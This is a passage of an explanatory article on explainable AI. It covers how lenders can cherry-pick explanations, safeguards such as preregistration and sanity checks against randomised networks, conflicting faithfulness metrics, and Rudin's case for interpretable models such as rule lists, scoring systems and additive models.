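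The auditor found violations within the first ten cases when the provider claimed to minimise distance. When the provider instead claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found none in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. Many counterfactuals tie on the number of changes, so a provider can choose among them without breaking the stated rule. A larger audit is more likely to catch violations, since an auditor who drew only ten of those 100 cases at random would miss all eight about 42 percent of the time.

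Auditors often have less access than this. If they don't know the seeds, they have to judge whether the reported explanations look worse than typical ones, which is hard because explanations vary randomly between runs. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds, where one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the selected explanations looked better than the unrestricted ones. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and a narrower search sometimes reaches a simple one sooner.

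Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either. An auditor can rerun it to confirm that the stated procedure can produce the explanation, but she still won't know whether the bank tried forty other seeds and deleted the results, because the final code doesn't record those runs.

Comparing explanations of different decisions can occasionally expose a false claim about the model. Suppose a bank claims to use a linear model, but tells one refused applicant that a higher income would have helped and another that a lower income would have. A linear model gives income a single weight, so raising income must move every applicant's score in the same direction, and the bank's claim must be false. This check only works when the stated type of model is simple enough to rule out some combinations of explanations.

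### Fixing the choices in advance

Because selection is hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's freedom beforehand. The bank would write down its question, model, method, ranking rule and tie-breaking rule before producing any explanations. It would also commit to a set of seeds and a limit on computation, stated as a number of search steps because the amount of searching done in a given time depends on the hardware.

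This catches the analyst from the last section, who changed a setting because the first answer surprised her. But Sharma and colleagues, who studied deliberate searches for a convenient model, warn that the plan must cover the whole range of models and settings that automated software might try. The plan also has to come before any experiments, since a bank could experiment privately and then register the plan that worked.

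A plan doesn't make the chosen method right. An analyst who always uses conditional replacement will consistently give credit to features the model ignores. Coker and colleagues add that even reasonable, unbiased researchers would reach different conclusions, because they would register different plans. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators and industries to agree on common specifications, at least in fields such as banking.

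### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

Another safeguard is to run the explanation method on a model that can't contain what the explanation is supposed to show. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made this test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. If a saliency map depends on what the network learned, it should change a lot in both tests.

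Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map when all the weights were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomizing much of the network scrambled the signs of its scores but left the outline of a bird visible, so a person judging by eye would have missed the change.

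Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that the test is a poor way to rank methods. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it changes completely when the weights do. A faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers filter out the grass in a photograph, the grass can't affect the output, so it should be dark on the map both before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images to see which regions affected the output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients. The test can therefore raise doubts about a method whose maps barely depend on the model, but passing it is very weak evidence of faithfulness.

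*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the analysis ran a great many tests without correcting for their number. The proposed remedy is to apply the same explanation method to B randomised copies of a network and calculate

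p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised networks. Much of the information was already in the words, and the random layers preserved it. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised networks. For the locations of places, probes on the final layers of a small Pythia model clearly did, so the test doesn't reject every probe result.

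Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a long list of features, need a similar check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained ones with versions that had some components fixed at random values. In one version, each feature's direction could turn at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point.

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
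|---|---|---|
| Can a language model predict from a feature's description which texts activate it? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Does a single feature pick out a concept, such as positive sentiment? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can researchers change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These numbers make the baselines look somewhat better than they are. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions entirely, the score for changing facts dropped to around 0.6. Still, with more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

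Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, so they could check the answers. All four designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activity, but three found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth found 43 percent. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

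A comparison with random networks identifies explanations that would have appeared whatever the network had learned. If two explanations both pass this test, it can't show which is right, so it wouldn't have settled which of the thousands of XOR circuits was the right one.

### Predicting an intervention before running it

Researchers can try to separate explanations that all fit by looking for an experiment where the explanations predict different results. *Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example of explanations that all fit. A network has one input, X, and two internal parts, A and B, which both copy X. The network outputs 1 if A or B is 1. If researchers test a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all reproduce the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single explanation,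 because A alone and B alone are equally small.

Setting X to 0 and forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1. If only B mattered, the output would be 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both parts.

The prediction should come before the experiment, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. Suppose the bank's analyst thinks account age is the main reason for Dana's refusal. She could write down that raising it from 40 months to 60 will lift Dana's chance of approval above 50 percent, and that paying off $1,500 of debt will not. Then she runs the forest on both altered applications. If the debt payment alone gets Dana approved, the analyst has to report that.

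The test depends on choosing an intervention that separates the explanations. We know which one does this in the small network, but finding one in a large network is an open problem. An intervention can also activate a normally dormant pathway, as in the earlier two-neuron example. And one successful prediction about Dana doesn't establish what would happen to anyone else.

### Testing on cases kept aside

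An explanation may fit the cases the analyst used to develop it but fail on others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) checks for this as analysts check ordinary models, by testing on new data. It builds a predictor from each method's explanations and measures how closely that predictor matches the black box on those data.

Testing an explanation on held-out cases catches explanations that are fitted too closely to a few examples, and it would expose an analyst who had illustrated a general claim with three convenient applicants. It misses any mistake that the new cases share with the old ones, so it wouldn't catch the surrogate that uses collection calls in place of missed payments. The test also becomes less reliable when the cases are reused. An analyst who tries ten explanations on the same held-out cases and reports the best one has made another selection,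 and she needs fresh cases to check it.

### Reporting the range

The safeguards so far are meant to eliminate explanations, while the hacking interval of Coker and colleagues reports the range of results that remains. The version described earlier covers every model that fits the data well enough. In another version, which suits the bank better, the analyst lists the acceptable settings and calculates the result under each.

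Suppose two settings are acceptable for Dana's case. With independent replacement, debt lowers her chance of approval by 17.5 points and account age lowers it by 12.5. With conditional replacement, debt lowers it by 13 points and account age by 17. The interval for account age is 12.5 to 17 points, so its contribution is substantial under either setting. The interval for account age minus debt is −5 to +4 points, which includes zero, so the analyst can't honestly name either one as the main reason. If the analyst had reported both runs from the start, her preference for account age wouldn't have affected the explanation.

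An interval can also reveal a suspicious result. Coker and colleagues calculated intervals for individual defendants' risk scores and found some COMPAS scores outside them. No model they counted as reasonable would have produced those scores, which they took as evidence that COMPAS scores may sometimes be calculated incorrectly. They also point out that if reasonable analyses could give widely different results but published studies all agree, the researchers may share a bias. Sharma and colleagues propose that a reviewer run many plausible analyses and check whether the reported explanation is extreme compared with the results.

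Someone still has to decide which analyses are acceptable, and a narrow list gives a reassuringly narrow interval. The interval also does not protect against an error shared by every analysis on the list.

### Agreement proves little, and the metrics conflict too

Agreement among several methods is not enough reason to trust an explanation, because methods often agree when they are nearly the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for a common type of network and under certain conditions, two methods with different names give exactly the same scores as Gradient times Input. An analyst who ran all three would learn nothing from the second and third. The agreement that Krishna and colleagues found between plain gradients and SmoothGrad is weak evidence for much the same reason. Methods can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption, so agreement is stronger evidence when the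 methods would go wrong in different ways.

Scoring the explanations for faithfulness runs into a similar problem, because the scores conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Infidelity* measures how badly the attribution scores predict the change in output when someone alters the input. The other two apply to explanations that pick out a set of features. If s(x) is the model's score for the full input, then

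sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the chosen features), where lower is better

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except the chosen features), where higher is better

Suppose a model scores the risk of default for an applicant with a missed payment, a collection call and high debt. A missed payment, a collection call, or both give a score of 0.7. High debt alone gives 0.5, and high debt with either a missed payment or a collection call gives 0.9.

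| Explanation | Score with it alone | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| High debt | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The missed payment ranks higher on sufficiency because it comes closer to producing the full score by itself. Debt ranks higher on comprehensiveness because no other feature can replace it, whereas the call can replace the missed payment. An analyst who wants to blame either feature can therefore cite a standard metric.

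Such conflicts are common. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two metrics for language models' written explanations gave opposite results on 48 percent of cases in one dataset. *DocXEval* (2026) found that the rankings from two of its faithfulness metrics did not correlate with those from the rest. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four metrics on explanations known to be perfectly faithful. None gave them a perfect score. Two averaged a little under 0.8, and another rated their fidelity very low.

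Adding more metrics doesn't necessarily help. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics with similar mechanisms tend to give similar rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several kinds of metrics and reporting where their results differ.

Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation should narrow the choice. Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices and left others open. In the example above, comprehensiveness is the better measure for an applicant who wants to know which single problem to fix, because clearing the missed payment alone would leave her score at 0.9.

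### An order of work for Dana's refusal

The order matters because some of these safeguards lose their value once the analyst has seen an explanation. For Dana, the bank could proceed like this:

1. Write down the question. "Which changes to Dana's application would have got her approved?" calls for different methods from "Why is her score below average?"
2. Fix the method, the acceptable settings, the seeds, the ranking rule and the faithfulness metric. Have someone outside the team keep a log of every run, since published code won't reveal the discarded ones.
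3. Train several forests on shuffled repayment records and explain Dana's result under each. If account age looks just as important there, the explanation isn't evidence of anything the real forest learned.
4. Run the planned explanations on the real forest. Where they conflict, find a change to Dana's application on which they disagree, record the predictions, and only then run the forest.
5. If the bank wants to claim anything about applicants in general, test the claim on refused applicants whom the analyst hasn't looked at.
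6. Report the range over all the acceptable settings, together with any predictions that failed.

The bank may have to tell Dana that her debt and the age of her accounts both counted heavily against her, and that it can't say which counted more.

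## What is the argument for using interpretable models instead?

The bank needed six steps to explain Dana's refusal responsibly, and it might still be unable to name the main reason. Under the two-rule model, she could have checked the refusal by hand. The 2019 argument by Rudin for using such models is mainly about high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail, medical treatment and loans, and about *troubleshooting*, the work of finding out what is wrong with a model. It goes roughly like this:

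1. For high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, people need to know what a model actually computes.
2. A post-hoc explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, so people can't be sure it is right about the case in front of them.
3. A black box with an explanation is also harder to use correctly. People make mistakes entering its inputs, struggle to combine its output with other information, and have two models to troubleshoot.
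4. For most of these problems, someone who makes the effort can probably find an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
5. So for these purposes, people should use an interpretable model unless serious attempts to build an accurate one have failed.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy. If a readable model predicts as well as the forest, even a small doubt about the forest's explanations is a reason to switch, since the bank loses only the effort of building the new model. If the forest is much more accurate, the bank has to weigh that doubt against the extra mistakes the readable model would make.

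People also differ in how much they need to know. A regulator may need the whole lending policy, while Dana may only need to know what to change.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." If the bank had an explanation of the forest that was short enough to read and gave the forest's answer for every possible applicant, it could use the explanation instead of the forest. So if the bank still needs the forest, its readable explanation must give a different answer for at least one possible applicant.

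Her example is an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the black box either.

Part of this argument is too pessimistic. The bank can run both models on any applicant and withhold the explanation when they disagree. If it has tested the forest's predictions on thousands of loans, it can also have grounds for trusting them without any explanation.

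But withholding explanations may fail the people who most need them. Suppose the forest refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the explanation model would have approved 100 of them but agrees with the forest about everyone else. The two models agree on 90 percent of applicants, yet the bank has no explanation for a third of its refusals. Even where the models agree, they may use different variables. The surrogate that used collection calls in place of missed payments agreed with the lender's model about everyone. The share of wrong explanations could therefore be well above 10 percent.

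Rudin's argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A statement about one case can be entirely correct without doing that. If the bank reruns the forest with $1,500 less debt and the forest approves Dana, then she would have got the loan with that much less debt. Rudin has a different objection to such counterfactuals. The bank should tell Dana about the change that is easiest for her, but it doesn't know whether she would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job, and Dana may not know either until she tries.

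### Is an incomplete explanation a wrong one?

Physicists who calculate how long a steel ball takes to fall off a table usually ignore air resistance. Their calculation isn't strictly true, but air makes almost no difference to the ball, and leaving it out makes the effect of gravity easier to see. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate distortion an *idealization*. Sullivan (2024) uses the idea in *SIDEs* to answer Rudin, arguing that an explanation isn't deceptive merely because it departs from the model, since scientists have not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth. According to Oh and Jin, philosophers disagree about what idealizations are but agree that their value doesn't come from accuracy.

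On this view, the bank should ask whether the detail it leaves out matters to the question. Physicists can't ignore air resistance when they drop a feather. Likewise, the bank can't leave out Dana's debt, though it can leave out a feature that moved her chance of approval by half a percentage point.

Rudin would call many of these accounts "summaries of predictions" too, because they show how predictions vary with the features but not how the model computes them. The label would prevent some mistakes. For example, a defendant who learns from a "summary" that a tool's scores tend to be higher for people of his race has less reason to conclude that the tool uses race as an input than if the same account were called an "explanation."

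But the label doesn't fit every simplified account. Suppose the forest relies heavily on debt and account age and only slightly on its 21 other features. "Mainly your debt and the age of your accounts" would then be a rough description of the computation itself, and Dana would be right to believe it. People simplify readable models too. A loan officer who tells Dana only that her accounts are too new has left out the second rule, but because the model is readable, Dana can compare the officer's remark with the complete rules.

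So an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, contrary to what Rudin claims, but this doesn't justify the methods in use. Sullivan examined leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods and found that they are subject to "idealization failure", for which she suggests remedies. Analysts defending an explanation as an idealization have to show that its omissions don't matter, and the faithfulness metrics they might use to show this often conflict.

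### Typing errors, missing facts and two models to fix

COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

So about 73 percent of forms would contain an error, compared with about 3 percent for a model with three inputs. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined bail decisions, and that two identical people could get different decisions because of a single typing error.

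Many errors won't change a score enough to matter, though, and one wrong entry out of three probably distorts the score more than one out of 130. The example is also a stronger argument against long forms than against black boxes. Rudin herself says COMPAS would probably be an interpretable model if its owner published it, but clerks would still have to enter 130 items. Publication would instead help a defendant find the error and recalculate the score.

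Judges also have information that a model doesn't use. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to consider it themselves. Many may not realise this, and a judge who assumes that the score already covers it will give it too little weight. Either a readable model or a published list of a complicated model's inputs would reveal the omission. But the judge also has to decide how far the seriousness of the crime should move the score, which is harder with a complicated model because she can't see how far the other facts moved it.

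Explanations can complicate troubleshooting because a strange one may reflect a fault in the black box or in the explanation itself, so the analyst has to investigate both. Still, an unreliable explanation can provide a useful hint. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She accepts that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this problem too.

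Rudin's best evidence about troubleshooting comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team made larger gains by reading the models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful features. Rudin concludes that interpretability can increase accuracy. However, this is only one project, and she doesn't compare what the team learned with what it could have learned from a black box and post-hoc explanations.

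### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Many researchers assume that interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin criticises a chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the American military's research agency, because its axes have no scale and it isn't based on data.

She also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. It relies on the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class that performs nearly as well as the best one. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well. If the Rashomon set is large and its models' predictions vary, some of them are probably close to a simple model, and that simple model will be nearly as accurate. The argument can hold even when the process that generated the data is complex.

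The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. The lender who recorded missed payments and collection calls had 16 possible rules. Four of them came within one percentage point of the best, so the ratio was 25 percent. Two of those four used only one feature.

A much smaller ratio can be enough. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, imagine a large class of complex models with 100,000 simple ones scattered through it at random. If a share r of the class is good, the chance that none of the simple models is good is about (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If r is 0.0053 percent, that chance is about 0.5 percent, so at least one simple model is almost certainly good.

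In practice, simple models aren't scattered at random, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't assume they are. It shows that a large, spread-out Rashomon set must contain many simple models. The main conditions are that a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss only slightly, and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it.

The condition about closeness can fail, so the argument gives a reason to expect a simple model but doesn't prove that one exists for a particular dataset. Suppose an outcome is "yes" exactly when an odd number of ten yes-or-no features are present, and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. Someone who knows only nine of the features can do no better than guess, so an accurate decision tree has to test all ten and needs about 1,000 endpoints. Reversing the full tree's answer at any ten endpoints lowers its accuracy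 by less than one percentage point. This gives more than 10²³ different near-best models, none of which is a short tree. The rule can still be stated in one sentence, but an analyst who searched only among trees would not find it in that form.

### What the tests found

Semenova and colleagues looked for the pattern in 38 standard datasets. They ran five algorithms on each, including logistic regression, single decision trees and random forests. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling trees seven questions deep and counting those whose error was within five percentage points of the best algorithm's.

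Where the ratio was largest, the five algorithms' training results were within about five percentage points of one another, and the models did about as well on new data as on the training data. So the simpler algorithms performed roughly as well as the complex ones. But a difference of five points would mean 50 more mistakes per thousand applicants, which is a lot for a lender. On the FICO data, the difference between the forest and the rule sets was only 14 mistakes per thousand.

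Even a "large" ratio was only around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent, and a small one was 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less, so the calculation with randomly scattered models offers no reassurance here. The ratios are probably this small largely because of how the trees are counted. A tree seven questions deep has 128 endpoints, each of which can predict yes or no, so every arrangement of questions gives about 3 × 10³⁸ trees, nearly all of them absurd. The evidence for the theory is that relatively larger ratios went along with similar performance, even though all the ratios were tiny.

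Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest running several different algorithms. If they perform about equally well, it may be worth searching for a simpler model. Running the algorithms takes much less work than measuring the Rashomon set, and often less than starting the search without knowing whether it is likely to succeed. They caution that trees may be a poor stand-in for other models on data such as images.

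### Why noise favours simple models

Two applicants with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses her job. Such outcomes are *noisy*, meaning that chance partly determines them. Semenova, Chen and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noise helps explain why simple models often do well. They cite estimates that 8.0 to 38.5 percent of labels in real datasets are noisy.

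Suppose one model is wrong about 10 percent of applicants and another about 14 percent. If random noise flips each applicant's recorded outcome with a probability of 20 percent, the first model's error rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26 percent, and the second's to 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 86 = 28.4 percent. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so a tolerance of 3 points now includes both models.

Noise also affects what analysts do, in a sequence that Semenova and colleagues describe:

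1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
2. Models that look good on the training data therefore do worse on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out cases, and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is near the best, so an even simpler one may do.

They tested parts of this sequence separately. On four datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as they added noise. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was higher in simpler model classes. When they flipped up to 25 percent of the labels in 12 datasets, with 25 random draws at each noise level, the number of near-best trees rose on average. Those trees' predictions also became more varied for most datasets. The variety stayed about the same for the FICO credit data, probably because those data were already noisy.

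Semenova and colleagues conclude that people who use black boxes for bail, healthcare and loans rely on the false premise that black boxes are likely to be more accurate. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they mostly count good models within simple classes and don't compare those models with the best black box for each problem. In their mathematical analysis, noise also has less influence as the dataset grows, so a lender with millions of records might still gain from a complex model. They acknowledge that the link between noise and a larger Rashomon set is supported mainly by experiments.

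### Secrecy, profit and two proposed rules

Rudin thinks companies have a financial reason to prefer black boxes. She reports that a list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from Florida. But a company can't easily charge for each use of a model that anyone could copy onto a card. If it keeps a simple model secret, outsiders may still work out the rules from the outputs, so the company has an incentive to make the model more complicated.

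The company that sells a model is also unaffected by its individual mistakes, even though an error in a complicated score may keep a prisoner in prison for extra years. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter that described the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed that it was dangerous. BreezoMeter's model is proprietary, so Rudin expects that outsiders will never learn what went wrong.

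One defence of keeping a model secret is that it stops people from gaming it. Rudin replies that people can game a model only if it is badly designed, since a good credit score should rise only when someone becomes a better risk. That standard is hard to meet. Dana's debt ratio improved when her card issuer raised her limit, although she owed as much as before. Lenders may not have useful features that avoid this problem.

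Readable models also take more work. Finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem, and analysts need to know the field well enough to choose meaningful features. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin considers this cheaper than using a flawed model. Since she doesn't expect the market to fix the incentives, she proposes two possible rules:

- For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.
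- Anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

The ban would let regulators treat the sale of an unnecessary black box as a kind of false advertising. To keep companies interested, funders could pay a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. Rudin accepts that a ban could discourage useful industry work if regulators applied it too broadly.

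A regulator would also have to decide what "equally well" means. A test on 1,000 applicants could easily miss a gap as small as the one between the forest and the rule sets. The regulator would need a definition of "interpretable" too, and Rudin says there can't be a single definition for every field.

The reporting rule avoids some of these problems because it leaves the decision to the buyer. But a seller could put little effort into an interpretable model and report the poor result. Rudin complains that machine-learning researchers already neglect the methods they compare with their own. She expects the fear of criticism to make companies more careful, but this seems plausible only if outsiders can get the data and try to build a better model.

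### Does the argument extend to language models?

Rudin has kept to the main argument. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) again used the Rashomon effect to argue that accurate simple models exist, and described the effect as mostly good news. They aimed the argument particularly at tabular data with noisy outcomes. Rudin's 2025 essay on Breiman also relies on the Rashomon effect.

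The 2019 article covers images as well as tables. Rudin describes neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as a typical head or throat. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The article doesn't discuss language models, and the experiments on Rashomon ratios give little reason to expect that a short rule list could read and answer an arbitrary letter.

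Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but argues that her remedy assumes a choice many institutions no longer have: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." This objection is strong for tasks that require understanding free text, but weaker for a decision like Dana's, since a bank that uses a language model to read her documents can still use the two rules to decide on the loan.

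Leonelli's own proposal divides the work in a similar way. For an application for state benefits, a language model would read the documents and suggest values for facts such as income, residency and employment. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with stated probabilities for how each depends on others, would then do the reasoning. Officials and experts would specify the network in advance, so an applicant could challenge a particular link in it. If the network's calculations showed that the suggested facts were inconsistent, the system would query the language model again. A second language-model step would put the result into words. Leonelli regards the translation from text into the network's variables as the least certain part of the design. If the language model misread Dana's payslip in a way that fitted her other facts, the network could reason correctly from the wrong income.

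## How are interpretable models built, and how accurate are they?

Rudin's case for interpretable models depends on their being about as accurate as black boxes. How their accuracy compares depends on the kind of model and, even more, the kind of data.

Most methods for building a readable model follow one recipe. The builder picks a class of models that people can read, such as short lists of rules, and a computer searches that class for the model with the lowest value of

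average loss on the training data + C × penalty for being hard to read

*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) adapts this formula from earlier work by Rudin and others. The constant C sets how much accuracy the builder will give up for readability. The penalty varies with the field. An insurer may penalise jagged price curves, while a court may only want a model that fits on a card.

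### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case decides it. CORELS, an algorithm from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looks for the list that minimises

R = error rate + λ × K

where K is the number of rules, not counting the default at the end. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and λ is 0.01. A list with two rules and 340 errors has R = 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36. If a third rule cuts the errors to 325, R falls to 0.325 + 0.03 = 0.355 and the rule stays. If it only cuts them to 332, R rises to 0.362 and the rule goes. Each new rule has to remove more than 10 errors to earn its place.

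Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible lists. In one problem, CORELS had 122 ready-made conditions to choose from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These conditions can form about 25 billion lists of up to five rules, and about 5 × 10²⁰ of up to ten. Angelino and colleagues estimate that a laptop would need 21 million years to check all the lists of up to ten rules one by one. Older methods add whichever rule looks best at each step. This is fast, but it can miss the best list, and the analyst can't tell by how much.

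CORELS avoids most of the checking by ruling out many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and 300 errors, so R is 0.33. If another list begins with a pair of rules that gets 320 cases wrong, later rules can't correct those errors, because the first rule that matches a case determines its prediction. Every list that begins with this pair therefore has an R of at least 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34, so CORELS discards them all.

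CORELS also counts unavoidable errors in advance. If two people have identical records but different outcomes, any list must get one of them wrong. With this shortcut, the search over the 122 conditions took about a minute and examined some 28 million partial lists. Without it, the program ran for more than two hours before reaching its memory limit.

When the search finishes, the analyst has a proof that no list made from those conditions has a lower R on the training data. The proof doesn't cover lists made from other conditions, and it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases.

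Angelino and colleagues used CORELS on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. A typical result was:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
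- Otherwise, predict no.

Such lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on people kept out of training. COMPAS was right 66.0 percent of the time, counting a medium or high score as a yes. None of eight other algorithms, including random forests, did better by a statistically significant margin. Even a list that used only age and prior offences was about as accurate.

This is good evidence that the long COMPAS questionnaire added little for these defendants, but weaker evidence for simple models in general. Predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54 percent of the time, so none of the models predicted reoffending well. A complex model can't show an advantage when the data contain so little information about who will reoffend.

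The lists also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, much as COMPAS did. But a reader can see a likely reason in the rules, which depend on youth and prior offences. Black defendants in these data tended to be younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes against 2.6 for white defendants.

A rule list is a decision tree that branches on only one side. Full trees are harder to optimise because there are many more of them at any given depth. Standard methods choose whichever split helps most immediately, which can fail badly. Suppose people default exactly when they have one of two features but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature alone predicts default, so such a method finds no useful first split, although a tree with two levels would predict it perfectly.

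Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, or GOSDT, searches over whole trees instead and uses bounds to rule out most of them. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found that it produces smaller trees than the standard methods with competitive accuracy. They also found that methods that explicitly search for small models take much longer to train.

### Scoring systems

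A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts and compares the total with a threshold. Angelino and colleagues discuss one that Goel and colleagues proposed in 2016 to help New York police decide whether to search someone they had stopped for suspected weapon possession. Goel and colleagues began with a regression on 7,705 variables, cut these to 98, kept the three with the largest weights, and rounded those weights. An officer would add 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for the sights and sounds of criminal activity.

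This sum is easy to do, but the rounding left only six possible thresholds. At a threshold of 1, officers would have searched more than 30 percent of the people in the data, and at any higher threshold they would have found less than a quarter of the weapons. Using the rule lists from CORELS, they would have found at least 40 percent of the weapons while searching well under 25 percent of the people.

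The scoring system lost accuracy partly because of how its designers simplified it, and another model of about the same size was more accurate. In a 2019 article, Rudin recommends letting the computer search over whole-number points directly, so that it accounts for the effect of rounding as it chooses them.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own curve, reads a value off each curve, and adds the values up. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes the general form as

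g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ is an optional surface for a pair of features that matter in combination. For a yes-or-no outcome, the function 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a probability.

Suppose Dana's bank had such a model. It starts at 0.2, subtracts 0.5 for her debt and 0.4 for the age of her accounts, and adds 0.3 for her payment record. The total is −0.4, which gives a 40 percent chance of approval. The bank doesn't need SHAP to divide up this total, because the model computes it by adding these numbers.

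Statisticians have used additive models since the 1980s. The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it learns its curves:

1. It takes one feature and fits a shallow decision tree, using only that feature, to the model's current errors. It adds the result to that feature's curve.
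2. It does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all of them many times.
3. It looks for pairs of features that matter in combination and adds surfaces for them.
4. It repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the curves.

The finished model is a set of lookup tables. Other designs use a small neural network for each curve. Laub and colleagues built a model of this kind for insurance that can force a curve to be smooth, or to only rise or only fall. They report that it beat other methods in most of their comparisons.

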